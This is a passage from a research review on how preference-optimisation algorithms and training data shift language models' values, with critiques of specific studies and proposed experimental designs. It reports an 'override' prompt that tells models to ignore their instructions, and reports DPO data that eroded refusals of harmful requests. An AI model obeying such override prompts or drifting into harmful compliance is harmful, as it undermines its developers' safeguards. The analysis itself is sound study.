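The sentence may just have the direction reversed. If it does describe the measurements correctly, one possible explanation is that under plain gradient descent a smaller beta would shrink every early update in a short run, but Adam removes that effect. Likelihood displacement could also explain them. If a smaller beta moved more probability to neutral answers, the support share could change less even though the model was further from the reference. Measuring the KL divergence from the reference at each beta would distinguish these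 cases. Until someone does, the sweep is weak evidence that the reference model anchors DPO.

### Did the margin limit SimPO?

SimPO shifted stances less than DPO did on most of the synthetic pairs. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to SimPO's margin, $\gamma$. They argue that the training signal rapidly diminishes once the preferred answer leads by $\gamma$. They found that changing $\gamma$ over a wide range hardly affected the size or timing of the drift, and concluded that the drift is small because of the structure of the objective.

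I think that result is evidence for the opposite. If reaching the margin had stopped the updates, a larger margin should have allowed more drift. It had no effect, as one would expect if most pairs were still far from the point where their updates fade.

The formula supports this reading. SimPO's weight for a pair is $\sigma(\gamma-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the preferred answer's lead in average log-probability per token. A pair that exactly meets the margin still has a weight of one half, as every DPO pair does at the first step. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the weight falls to 5% only when $d$ reaches about 1.7. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's weight reaches 5% when the total log-probability gap has widened by about 29, or about 0.1 per token for two 300-token answers. SimPO should therefore keep pushing the answers apart long after DPO has nearly stopped, although some pairs will start with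 part of the lead.

The drift times suggest an unfinished run too. On the pairs that preferred support, SimPO raised the support score by more than 0.1 on six topics. On four of those, the score came close to its peak only in the last tenth or so of training, even though the learning rate was by then almost zero. DPO came close to its peak about halfway through on all six. (For immigration, the paper's text gives a SimPO drift time of 0.34, but its full table gives 1.00.)

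None of this proves that the learning rate caused the small drift. Two more runs, SimPO at $1\times10^{-5}$ and DPO at $5\times10^{-7}$, would test it directly. If SimPO then drifted further than DPO, the learning rate would be the better explanation. If DPO still drifted further at the lower rate, the difference would have to come from something else, such as the loss.

### What the 40-fold gap leaves open

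Liu and colleagues removed existing leanings more easily with a second round of SFT than with DPO, as the objectives predict. But SFT's learning rate was also 40 times DPO's, and an undertrained DPO run would also preserve a leaning. Repeating the second SFT stage at $5\times10^{-6}$ would show how much of SFT's advantage comes from its loss. If that run also left the model near its starting point, the advice to use SFT for removing a leaning would depend on the higher learning rate rather than the loss.

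The gap in learning rates can't explain why amplification is greater in sequences that end in DPO, because DPO and GRPO had the same learning rate. The number of updates might contribute. The robustness checks that Liu and colleagues list cover random seeds, prompt templates, added general-purpose data, full-parameter training and instruction-tuned starting models, but don't include a sweep of learning rates or beta.

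### Recommended settings and what tuning changes

Unequal settings have a reasonable defence. Bhatia and colleagues took theirs from earlier papers that recommend them, so their comparison describes the methods roughly as people use them. That is useful to a developer who is choosing between DPO and SimPO and plans to follow published advice for each. Giving DPO an unusually low learning rate to match SimPO would not show this developer how the two recommended recipes compare.

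But the defence supports only the finding that one recipe shifts stances more than another, and only if the settings are typical. It doesn't justify attributing the difference to the margin or the reference model, because the recipes differ in other ways too.

That is doubtful for the DPO learning rate. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods that train directly on preference pairs, including DPO and SimPO. After SFT, they searched learning rates from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $1\times10^{-6}$ for every method. Bhatia and colleagues used a DPO rate ten times the top of that range and a SimPO rate within it.

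Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each method, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. After tuning, many previously reported advantages disappeared, and every method performed about as well as DPO or worse. Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no separate SFT stage and no beta. Adding both improved them, so part of their apparent weakness came from the training set-up.

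The choice between pairwise and pointwise losses still made a difference after tuning. Pairwise losses such as DPO and SimPO compare the two answers with each other, while pointwise losses raise the score of the preferred answer and lower the score of the rejected one independently. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that this choice affected quality more than the kind of score the loss used. The gaps appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty, so they might not show up on a benchmark that is too easy or too hard.

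These results concern the quality of answers, not their stance, so two methods could tie on an instruction-following benchmark and still produce models with different positions on immigration. But the study shows that differences between losses can shrink or vanish once each method gets a fair search.

An earlier study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tried to rank the effects of data and algorithm. It trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with DPO on 14 preference datasets. Better data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to about 8%. The study then compared PPO and DPO on five datasets, using the same preference pairs for both. PPO did better by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains.

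Averaged over all the benchmarks and the five datasets, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO, but the gap depended strongly on the dataset and the benchmark. PPO's average lead on safety was 2.3 points, and nearly all of it came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena 2023, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. On truthfulness, PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on average but 2.2 points higher on UltraFeedback.

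Ivison and colleagues conclude that data matters most and the algorithm second. That ranking also reflects how many alternatives they tried, since 14 datasets offer more chances of a large difference than two algorithms do. Their benchmarks measure performance, so we would need a separate test to know whether the ranking holds for values.

### Three rules of comparison

The simplest rule is to give every algorithm the same learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of updates. This estimates the effect of replacing the loss in an otherwise unchanged training script. The result may hold only at the chosen learning rate, because a rate that suits SFT can ruin a model trained with DPO. Running each algorithm at two or three shared rates shows whether the difference between the algorithms depends on the rate.

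Beta can't be shared in the same way, because it scales a different quantity in each of DPO, SimPO and PPO. Setting it to 0.1 in all three wouldn't make the runs comparable.

Alternatively, the experimenter can tune each algorithm separately, using a criterion unrelated to values, and score the models' values only afterwards. This estimates the difference a competent developer would see after optimising each algorithm for its ordinary purpose. Each algorithm should get the same number of trials. A search as large as the one by Gorbatovski and colleagues takes at least 24 runs per algorithm, or 72 for three algorithms.

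If the judge that scores answer quality also gives higher scores to cautious answers on abortion, tuning will favour settings that make the model cautious. Scoring quality on prompts about cooking, coding or summarising avoids most of this problem. Several settings may also tie for the best quality but produce different stances, so picking one would make the result depend partly on luck. It is safer to score the model's values at every setting whose quality is within a small, pre-chosen distance of the best, and to report the range. The chosen settings should then stay the same across all datasets, so that the learning rate doesn't change along with the data.

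A third rule is to compare runs at points where they have moved equally far from the starting model, or made equal gains on the training target. This estimates how much the stance changes for a given amount of overall change. Gorbatovski and colleagues make a similar comparison as a supplementary check, plotting answer quality against KL divergence from a reference model.

Matching runs on target gain works well when the value change is a side effect. For example, researchers can take DPO and PPO models that have improved equally on general instruction following and compare how far each has shifted on immigration. If the training pairs are about immigration, however, the gain on the target is the value change, so matching on it would remove the difference under study. Researchers then need to compare a different outcome, such as the shift on topics outside the training data.

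If one algorithm always moves the model further in practice, that is a real consequence of using it, but matching on distance deliberately excludes it from the comparison.

### A worked procedure for matching on distance

1. Start every run from the same fine-tuned model and keep a frozen copy of it. Train each algorithm at three learning rates, with at least three seeds per rate.
2. After warm-up, keep the learning rate constant. With a decaying rate, a checkpoint halfway through a long run is not equivalent to the end of a short one.
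3. Save checkpoints often at the beginning, when the model may move quickly, and less often later.
4. At each checkpoint, sample answers to a fixed set of prompts and use them to estimate the KL divergence from the frozen copy, $\hat D$. The sampling temperature must be 1, because lowering it to 0.7 changes the distribution that the answers come from. Compute the distance separately for general prompts and for prompts on the contested topics, and report the average answer length, since longer answers tend to give larger distances.
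5. Score the expressed values at the same checkpoints, with the same questions for every run.
6. Plot the change in stance against $\sqrt{\hat D}$. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the parameters while the stance changes roughly in proportion to it, so the square root gives a straighter line.
7. Compare the algorithms only at distances that both have reached. If one falls short, train it for longer instead of extending its line by guesswork. Resample the questions and seeds to get an interval for the difference.

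Suppose a DPO run and a SimPO run produce these invented results:

| Checkpoint | Distance $\hat D$ | $\sqrt{\hat D}$ | Change in support score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, early | 4 | 2 | +0.10 |
| DPO, middle | 16 | 4 | +0.20 |
| DPO, final | 100 | 10 | +0.50 |
| SimPO, final | 9 | 3 | +0.14 |

The final checkpoints differ by 0.36. At SimPO's final distance, DPO's change would be about +0.15, halfway between its first two checkpoints, so the difference at the same distance is only 0.01. In this example, DPO produces more drift because it moves the model further, and SimPO might produce as much if it trained for longer. If DPO's change at that distance had been +0.30, its updates would have been directed more towards the stance and less towards other features of the answers.

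Changes in length, tone and phrasing can account for most of a distance of 9. If a model went from supporting a policy in 30% of its answers to supporting it in 80%, and nothing else changed, its distance would be only about 0.5. Two models can therefore be equally far from the start for quite different reasons, so the general prompts are measured separately in step 4.

As a further check, the experimenter can compare each algorithm's curves at the three learning rates. If they coincide, the rate only determines how far along the curve a run gets in the time available. If they differ, the rate also affects what the model learns on the way, and the experimenter should treat it as another factor in the design.

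## Tracing values in a finished model that cannot be retrained in full

Researchers who want to know where a released model got its values can rarely repeat its whole training, let alone with every combination of data and algorithm (a crossed design). Their options depend on what the developer published. With only the final model, they can measure its values but not trace them. With a checkpoint from the end of each stage, they can find the stage at which a value changed. If they also have the training data, they can retrain a single stage with one thing changed. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family as the only recent, competitive open models that come with both post-training data and intermediate checkpoints. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from OLMo models.

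### How Olmo 3's values changed between stages

Sun, Conmy and Engels studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, and a longer post on the project, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, gives the details. They scored the pretrained model and the checkpoints after each of four post-training stages: SFT on worked reasoning, SFT on ordinary assistant answers, DPO, and finally reinforcement learning.

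Their test has 43,960 queries, each of which involves an implicit choice between two of 265 values, which include "trauma responsiveness" and "luxury". Claude 4 Opus wrote 14 sample responses to each query, ranging from very opposed (0) to very favourable (6) for each of the two values. A judge model uses these samples to place Olmo's response on both scales. The value with the higher position wins the query, and a Bradley–Terry model converts the wins into one score per value. Each value appears in about 330 queries on average, so the test can detect fairly small changes.

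Values changed most during the second SFT stage and DPO, less during the first SFT stage, and least during reinforcement learning. Safety-related values such as "age & developmental appropriateness" rose during SFT, whose data include explicit safety examples. They then fell during DPO, while values such as "goal orientation" and "sexual freedom & pleasure" rose. Because the scores come from contests between values, a value can fall in the ranking without becoming rarer in the model's answers if others become more common.

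The post suggests that reinforcement learning changed little because it rewarded only answers that a program can check. This explanation needs confirming, since the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a mixture of program-checked and model-judged rewards for the Think version of the model.

Refusals complicate all these results. For some values, the sample responses that favour the value most are nearly always refusals. A model can show respect for "intellectual property rights", for example, by declining to reproduce a text. Each value's refusal score is the share of its most favourable samples that are refusals. Across 12 leading commercial and open models, the value rankings often correlated strongly with this score, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of a model's measured profile across the 265 values may therefore reflect a general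 tendency to refuse or comply.

A second test used queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't refuse, and none of the samples were refusals. Value changes still correlated with the earlier refusal scores, though less strongly. So the safety-related values change together to some extent even when there are no refusals.

### Predicting the change from the preference data

Sun and colleagues also tried to use only the preference pairs and the pre-DPO model to predict how each value would change during DPO. Their method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads text.

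1. Feed the preferred and the rejected answer of each pair to the pre-DPO model, and subtract the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one.
2. Use the test's sample responses to find a direction in activation space for each value.
3. Take the dot product of each pair's difference with each value's direction, and average over the dataset.
4. Rank the 265 values by this average and compare the ranking with the actual changes after DPO.

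If $a(x,y)$ is the average activation for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $u_v$ is the direction for value $v$, the predicted change is

$$\hat c_v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i,y_{w,i})-a(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\cdot u_v=\bar d\cdot u_v .$$

The right-hand side reduces the whole dataset to one vector, $\bar d$, the average difference between preferred and rejected answers. This explains why 1% of a dataset gave nearly the same predictions as all of it. The formula contains no learning rate, beta or number of steps, so it can rank the changes but can't predict their size. A positive $\hat c_v$ doesn't mean that the value will rise, because a value's direction may include features, such as length or fluency, that nearly every dataset favours.

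For Olmo's DPO stage, the predicted and actual rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 (1 would be perfect agreement). Sun and colleagues were surprised that most of the value change during DPO came from a lower propensity to refuse, and that their method was probably detecting just this. If one habit moves most of the 265 scores, a method that correctly predicts the direction in which that habit changes will rank most of the values correctly. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than 265 independent correct predictions would be.

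The longer post applies the method to more models and calls the overall results "somewhat inconclusive". It also tests a version that uses gradients and one that replaces Olmo's activations with text embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that represent a text's meaning. Activations worked better for DPO and embeddings for SFT. The embeddings failed on a dataset of buggy code, whose text reads as harmless programming. Training on that code still lowered some safety-related values, and Olmo's activations predicted this moderately well. A dataset's effect can therefore depend on how the particular model represents it.

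The method failed on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. The preferred answers there are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that DPO would make Olmo safer, but Olmo became less safe. The post attributes this to even the preferred answers being much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. A model trained with DPO learns from more than the difference between the two answers in a pair, so someone who inspects only the labels can get the direction of the effect wrong.

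Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, made similar predictions with a different tool, a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into thousands of more interpretable features. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the dataset behind Olmo 3, with SFT and then DPO. The features that distinguished preferred from rejected answers predicted how the model's own answers would change, with an $R^2$ of 0.9 overall and 0.58 for particular kinds of prompt. They sampled the answers on prompts from Dolci, so these figures don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on new subjects. But the features also pointed to preference pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the model scored worse on safety benchmarks after DPO.

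### What a difference between two checkpoints shows

The difference between the checkpoints before and after DPO is the total effect of the DPO stage on that starting model. It can rule out some explanations. If a value's score is the same before and after DPO but jumps in a later stage, something in that later stage must have triggered the jump.

Comparing checkpoints from before and after a training stage can't isolate which part of the stage was responsible for a change in values, since nearly everything changes between one stage and the next. For the Think version of Olmo 3, SFT used about 2.3 million examples, mostly with answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, for two epochs. DPO used 200,000 pairs for one epoch, with preferred answers from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Some of the DPO prompts had not appeared in SFT. The developers also chose among checkpoints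 using benchmarks and informal "vibe tests", and the final SFT model is a weighted average of two models trained at different learning rates, so the measured effects of SFT and DPO include the effects of these choices too.

A training stage can also strengthen the influence of something the model learned in an earlier stage. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) tested whether OLMo-2-32B's choices depend on an internal direction that represents good and bad states. This dependence grew markedly during DPO, although the direction had hardly changed since pretraining. Someone who compared only the model's behaviour across stages would have attributed the whole effect to DPO.

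Here is an invented example. A model's caution score falls by 0.20 during DPO, and the preferred answers in the data are less cautious than the rejected ones by an average of 0.4. Write $g$ for this value gap (so $g=-0.4$), and suppose that the change in the score is

$$\delta=kg+c,$$

where $k$ is how strongly training responds to the gap and $c$ is a change that would happen whatever the labels. A nonzero $c$ is possible because refusals resemble one another. When DPO pushes down a badly written refusal, it may push down well-written ones too, through likelihood displacement.

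| Explanation | $k$ | $c$ | Original data | Filtered until $g=0$ | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences in the data | 0.5 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Side effect of the algorithm | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Half of each | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |

All three explanations fit the two checkpoints perfectly, and measuring the gap in the data doesn't help to choose between them, but retraining the stage with reversed labels does. If $\delta_+$ is the change with the original labels and $\delta_-$ the change with reversed ones, then the part that doesn't depend on the labels is $c=(\delta_++\delta_-)/2$ and the part due to the labels is $(\delta_+-\delta_-)/2$. Real training won't be exactly linear, but these two quantities are still a useful summary.

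### Retraining one stage

The rerun that needs the least compute removes the suspect examples and repeats the stage from the same checkpoint with the same settings. Xiao and Aranguri did this for a fault in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests if a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words" followed them. Before DPO, it almost never did. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 preference pairs by how closely the activation difference within the pair matched the change in behaviour, which cost about $30. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. They then reran the DPO stage with 30,000 pairs removed or reversed.

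| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove random pairs | 6.7% |
| Remove top-ranked pairs | 2.9% |
| Reverse random pairs | 5.0% |
| Reverse top-ranked pairs | 1.7% |

A large fall in the behaviour after filtering, as here, means that the removed pairs contributed to it under this algorithm. The random controls show how much of the fall comes from altering the dataset at all. Xiao and Aranguri report reductions of 63% for removal and 78% for reversal, relative to the unaltered run. Relative to the matching random runs, the reductions are 57% and 67%. The controls also show how noisy the results are. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.8%, 8.2% and 6.7%. This spread is wider than the published intervals of about ±0.5 points would suggest, because those intervals cover the choice of test prompts and not the variation between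 training runs.

If filtering changes nothing, the data may still be responsible. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* describes SFT runs on a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash with 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data. The resulting model often doubted that the year was 2026 when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers were Olmo's originals. The researchers then identified the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Dropping them from the Gemini-written data had almost no effect, but keeping them and substituting Olmo's answers removed the confusion. Apparently the remaining Gemini answers were enough to cause the confusion, but not when contrary examples were present. Replacing the suspect answers is therefore worth trying before concluding that the algorithm was the cause.

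Filtering can even strengthen a change. When the Olmo researchers fine-tuned the model on only the safer half of WildChat, it became safer than after training on the whole dataset, despite seeing fewer examples, because the removed half had been counteracting the change. A ranking of influential examples doesn't reveal this by itself. As *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out, every behaviour has a most influential example, and the ranking doesn't explain why opposing examples failed to prevent the behaviour.

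Reversing the labels takes about as much compute as filtering and is a stronger test, since the prompts and answers stay the same. If the value then moves in the opposite direction, the preferences in the data caused the original shift. If it still moves in the same direction, the cause must be something that doesn't depend on which answer is labeled as preferred, such as the subject matter of the pairs or a side effect of the loss.

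The Olmo researchers ran DPO on 16,000 pairs with the original labels and again with the labels reversed. With reversed labels, the values associated with refusal rose, and the changes were larger and easier to predict than with the original labels. The researchers concluded that making the SFT model safer is easier than undoing its existing safety. In the two-answer case, DPO should move the log-odds equally far in either direction. The asymmetry must therefore come from something that case leaves out, perhaps the way refusal spreads from one prompt to another, though with one run of each kind it could also be partly chance.

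Keeping the data and changing the loss takes more work, because the new loss has to be tuned separately. If DPO and SimPO produced the same shift from the same pairs across reasonable settings, the shift would not depend on the differences between the two losses. If only DPO produced it, the shift would depend on the loss, but it could also depend on the data.

Olmo 3's developers found a clear difference of this kind for skills. Further SFT on Qwen 3 32B's reasoning made the Think model worse, while DPO with the same kind of answers as the preferred responses made it better. However, DPO also trained the model away from a weaker model's answers, so the information in the data changed along with the loss.

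Bhalla and colleagues come closer to changing the loss alone. They kept the Dolci pairs but subtracted a multiple of a concept score from the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to each answer:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y).$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. A negative $\lambda$ rewards the concept instead. Using the correction to reward refusal of harmful requests increased those refusals fairly consistently across four models and kept much of DPO's gain in accuracy. Data that rewarded compliance therefore caused the loss of safeguards in ordinary DPO, but changing the loss function was enough to counter it without changing the data.

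Of the possible reruns, starting the stage from a different model takes the most compute, since it may require training that model first. If the same data and algorithm produce the same shift from several starting models, the shift doesn't depend on one model's history. If the shift appears from only one, an earlier stage or pretraining must have made it possible. Liu and colleagues found such a dependence on an earlier stage, where the mixture used for DPO determined whether GRPO could later remove a political leaning.

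Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO on Dolci reduced refusals of harmful requests in two Llama and two Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It also reduced refusals of harmless requests, which fits the finding that Olmo became less likely to refuse in general. The effect doesn't seem to require a particular pretrained model. But the Llama models had first gone through SFT on Dolci, and the Olmo models on their own versions of it, so SFT could also have contributed. The researchers did find that SFT contributed in another case. DPO still made the model more willing to write questionable fan fiction after they removed examples of it from the DPO data, and they found a much larger group of such examples in the SFT data.

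Repeating a stage this closely is feasible with open models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran OLMo 2's post-training with the developers' scripts. Its DPO configuration matched the one in the developers' logs, including the 2,905 steps, except for the starting model and bookkeeping details such as file paths.

### Why Bhatia and colleagues saw so little change

Bhatia and colleagues concluded that preference optimisation with ordinary datasets barely changes the values set by SFT. This conclusion seems to contradict the fall in Olmo's safety-related values during DPO.

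Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drift to the small value gap in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Dolci could have an equally small gap on immigration and still have a large one on refusal, because some of its pairs set compliance against refusal. This probably explains part of the difference between the results, but it can't explain all of it, because the Olmo researchers also ran DPO on each half of HH-RLHF and found notable value changes both times. The two studies used different starting models, settings and measures.

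Undertraining is a less likely explanation, at least for DPO, given the high learning rate that Bhatia and colleagues used for it.

The choice of measure looks more important. Bhatia and colleagues' judge counts refusals as neutral, so a model that refuses less should score as less neutral. The neutral score did fall in their UltraFeedback runs, by 0.05 to 0.24 on abortion, immigration and climate change under PPO, DPO and SimPO. They describe these shifts as minimal. Their UltraFeedback plots start from the model fine-tuned on WildChat, where most of the neutral answers they inspected were refusals. Both studies may have detected the same loss of refusals, which looks like a small drift on a three-way stance scale and a large one in a ranking of 265 values, many of them tied to refusing.

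Other measurements of Olmo 3 also suggest that the effect of each training stage depends on what is measured. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a standard model of risky choice to Olmo 3 checkpoints and found no systematic change from DPO or reinforcement learning. The 7B Think model, which had different DPO data, improved on the developers' own safety benchmarks from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 at the end of post-training.

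Bhatia and colleagues cite *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 Google DeepMind post by Josh Engels and others, as evidence that their pattern extends to safety. Engels and colleagues compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only SFT after pretraining. The two versions of each model scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful and harmless requests, cheating on a programming task, and 50,000 prompts from real users. The researchers had not expected this result and warn against extending it to other model families.

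The Gemini comparison covers all the later stages at once, so a fall in one stage and a recovery in the next would cancel out. It also doesn't show that the SFT algorithm itself is responsible. If the SFT answers came from an earlier Gemini that had been through reinforcement learning, training on them could pass on what that model learned there.

Testing the disagreement directly requires no training. Olmo 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints are public, so anyone can score them on V-PRISM, the stance test from Bhatia and colleagues, with a separate label for refusals. If refusals fall while the ratio of support to opposition stays the same, the two studies' findings about DPO's effect on a model are consistent, and only their definitions of a value differ.

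## Testing how far the answer holds

Models trained with two different algorithms can have equal agreement scores and still differ in important ways. One might change its answers when a prompt challenges them, while the other keeps them. They might also differ on subjects the training data never mentioned. An experimenter therefore has to test the trained models in other conditions to find out how far an effect of data or algorithm on the score reflects an effect on values.

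### Opinions or option numbers

Liu and colleagues retested their trained models on covered questions with four new prompts. Two of these changed only the framing, for example by asking which statement was closer to the model's own view. With those two prompts, the range of agreement scores across the eleven mixtures changed by at most 0.15.

Another prompt labelled the options with letters instead of numbers. This narrowed the range by 0.04 to 0.19 for models trained with SFT alone, but by 0.31 to 0.60 for models later trained with DPO or GRPO. So the algorithms may differ in how well their effects carry over to a new answer format, even when scores in the old format are similar.

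The last prompt kept the numbering but listed the options in reverse order. In most cases this reversed the effect of the mixture, so that models trained on more Democratic answers now gave more Republican ones. The training prompts had always used the original order, so a model could learn which number to give without learning anything about the opinion, and many seem to have done so.

Other models have this problem too. When Liu and colleagues gave the same prompts to three instruction-tuned models, the answers in reversed order differed from those under the other prompts on about half of the questions. The problem affects the study's conclusions because an algorithm that is good at linking questions to numbers will appear to be good at teaching values. Shuffling the options in every training example would remove the link. Until someone repeats the experiment that way, the differences between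 algorithms on covered questions are better evidence of which answers the models learned than of any opinions they acquired.

### Pushing against a model's answers

Liu and colleagues also tried to change the answers of 297 trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The first SFT stage had used only Republican answers, only Democratic answers or an even mixture, and one or two further stages followed with various mixtures. They used five interventions, each of which pushed the model towards the party it agreed with less:

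- **Endorsement.** The prompt mentions the other party's majority answer, in some versions as the view of most people or of researchers.
- **Override.** The prompt tells the model to ignore its instructions and give the other party's answer.
- **Steering.** The researchers add a vector to the model's activations, computed from the difference between Democratic and Republican answers.
- **Scaling back.** They halve the change that the last training stage made to the parameters.
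- **Continued fine-tuning.** They train the model on 40 more examples with the other party's answers, using questions that are not in the test.

The flip rate is the share of answers that switch to the other party's majority answer, out of those that matched the model's preferred party before the intervention. The table gives average flip rates for models with one more stage after the first SFT stage, excluding the few that ended up neutral.

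| Leaning after first stage → at the end | Models | Endorsement | Override | Steering | Scaling back | Continued fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral → Democratic | 15 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Democratic → Democratic | 20 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Republican → Democratic | 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Neutral → Republican | 15 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
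| Republican → Republican | 23 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Democratic → Republican | 9 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The models in the top three rows all favoured Democratic answers by the end, but the override prompt flipped 39% of the answers in one group and 2% in another. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's leaning after the first stage largely determines how stable the model is under prompts and steering. Their Qwen and OLMo models showed the same pattern for the two kinds of prompt, but not for steering.

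The neutral models may have been easier to change because their training labels were inconsistent, not because they lacked an early leaning. The first stage of training taught them to give conflicting answers to rewordings of the same question, which left them with low confidence. Comparing models that assign similar probabilities to the answer options would show whether an early leaning matters separately from confidence.

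Liu and colleagues also write that the later training methods explain little of the variation, but their more detailed results suggest an exception. Among models that went from neutral to Democratic, the override prompt flipped 19% of answers if the last stage was SFT, 37% if it was GRPO and 59% if it was DPO. Among those that went from neutral to Republican, the figures were 13%, 6% and 10%. Each figure is an average over only five models, but if the pattern holds up, data and algorithm interact, because the algorithm's effect on stability depends on which opinion the data favoured.

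Scaling back the last stage flipped about half of the answers when that stage had reversed an earlier leaning, and almost none when the leaning had stayed the same. This is partly expected, because a model halfway between two Republican models will probably be Republican too, while one halfway between a Republican and a Democratic model could be either.

The difference between algorithms is less clear. Halving DPO's update flipped 94% of answers in models that had gone from Republican to Democratic and 59% in models that had gone the other way. Halving SFT's update flipped 38% and 39%, respectively. The DPO models may have barely changed sides, perhaps because DPO's learning rate was a fortieth of SFT's, so the difference could come from the settings rather than the loss.

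With two stages after the first, continued fine-tuning undid reversals more effectively than scaling back. It flipped 83% of answers in models that had gone from Republican to Democratic and 62% in those that had gone from Democratic to Republican, compared with 57% and 21% for scaling back. Forty examples were enough, although nothing in the final agreement scores indicated that these models would be easy to change.

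### Students that learn a teacher's leaning

A model's political leaning can also matter when developers train another model on its answers. As described earlier, small student models picked up their teachers' leanings from answers to common-sense, general-knowledge and maths questions. The effect was small. On covered questions, the two teachers in a pair differed in agreement by an average of 62.8 percentage points, and their students by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model. On uncovered questions, the teachers differed by 29.2 points and the students by 1.0 to 3.8.

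The gap between students was largest when their teachers were trained with SFT–GRPO and smallest with SFT–DPO. Liu and colleagues chose teachers whose agreement scores differed by no more than 0.1 between training sequences, so those scores are unlikely to explain the pattern. The algorithm may affect how much of a leaning shows up in answers to unrelated questions.

Option numbers could explain part of the result. Each question in the common-sense dataset has two numbered options, and teachers answered "1" on anywhere from 13% to 95% of the questions. The biggest difference within a pair, 65 percentage points, was between the SFT–GRPO teachers trained on religion. In the religion questions used for training, one group's majority answer had the higher number 67% of the time, so a student that learned to prefer higher numbers would seem to agree with that group.

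This can't be the whole explanation, because students also learned leanings from answers to multiple-choice general-knowledge questions and from written solutions to maths problems. But it could have exaggerated the difference between training sequences. Comparing the sequences on the maths data alone would be a fairer test.

### Models that reason before answering

When Liu and colleagues had their models reason before answering, agreement stayed close to the training mixture on covered questions. On uncovered questions, it changed less with the mixture than when the models answered directly. Reasoning therefore seems to weaken the effect of the data, but it was not the only thing the experiment changed.

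For SFT and DPO, the training data included 60 to 120 words of reasoning that GPT-5.4 wrote to support each assigned answer. During GRPO, the models wrote their own reasoning. SFT and DPO therefore had more text to learn from than with direct answering, and another model had written the extra text. The two groups' reasoning was similar in length and use of hedging words, but it may have differed in other ways.

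One could separate these effects by training some models on the same text with the reasoning placed after the answer, so that they choose an option first. If their agreement scores also stayed close to the mixture, the added text would be the more likely cause. If the scores exaggerated the mixture again, the more likely cause would be reasoning before the answer.

After reasoning, the models put almost all their probability on one option at every mixture, probably because the reasoning usually settles the answer before the model reaches the option number. The option probabilities then no longer show how undecided the model was at the start, which is another reason to sample several chains of reasoning per question.

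Reasoning doesn't always make a model more balanced. Liu and colleagues also tested ready-made instruction-tuned models that they had not trained on opinions. On uncovered questions, these models' scores were on average 0.143 away from equal agreement when they answered directly and 0.207 when they reasoned first.

### Other starting models and training set-ups

Most of these experiments used LoRA instead of updating all of the model's parameters. To see whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues repeated the party experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base with full-parameter training and learning rates one-tenth as large. The models again exaggerated the imbalance in their data, on average more than with LoRA. This supports the general finding about data, but because the result is an average over the five training sequences, it doesn't show whether the algorithms still rank in the same order.

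Mixing in other data is a better check of the ranking. When half of the examples at every stage were general-knowledge questions, the sequences that amplified the imbalance most and least for Llama-3.1-8B did not change. SFT alone still amplified the imbalance on all three base models when general-knowledge questions outnumbered opinion questions five to one.

Small differences need caution because repeated runs gave different scores. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation of the agreement score at a given mixture was typically 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and sequence. SFT–DPO runs varied least on Llama and OLMo, but OLMo's SFT–GRPO–DPO runs varied most of all. For Qwen, the gap in party amplification between SFT–GRPO (+1.9 points) and SFT–DPO–GRPO (+6.1) could easily be partly chance.

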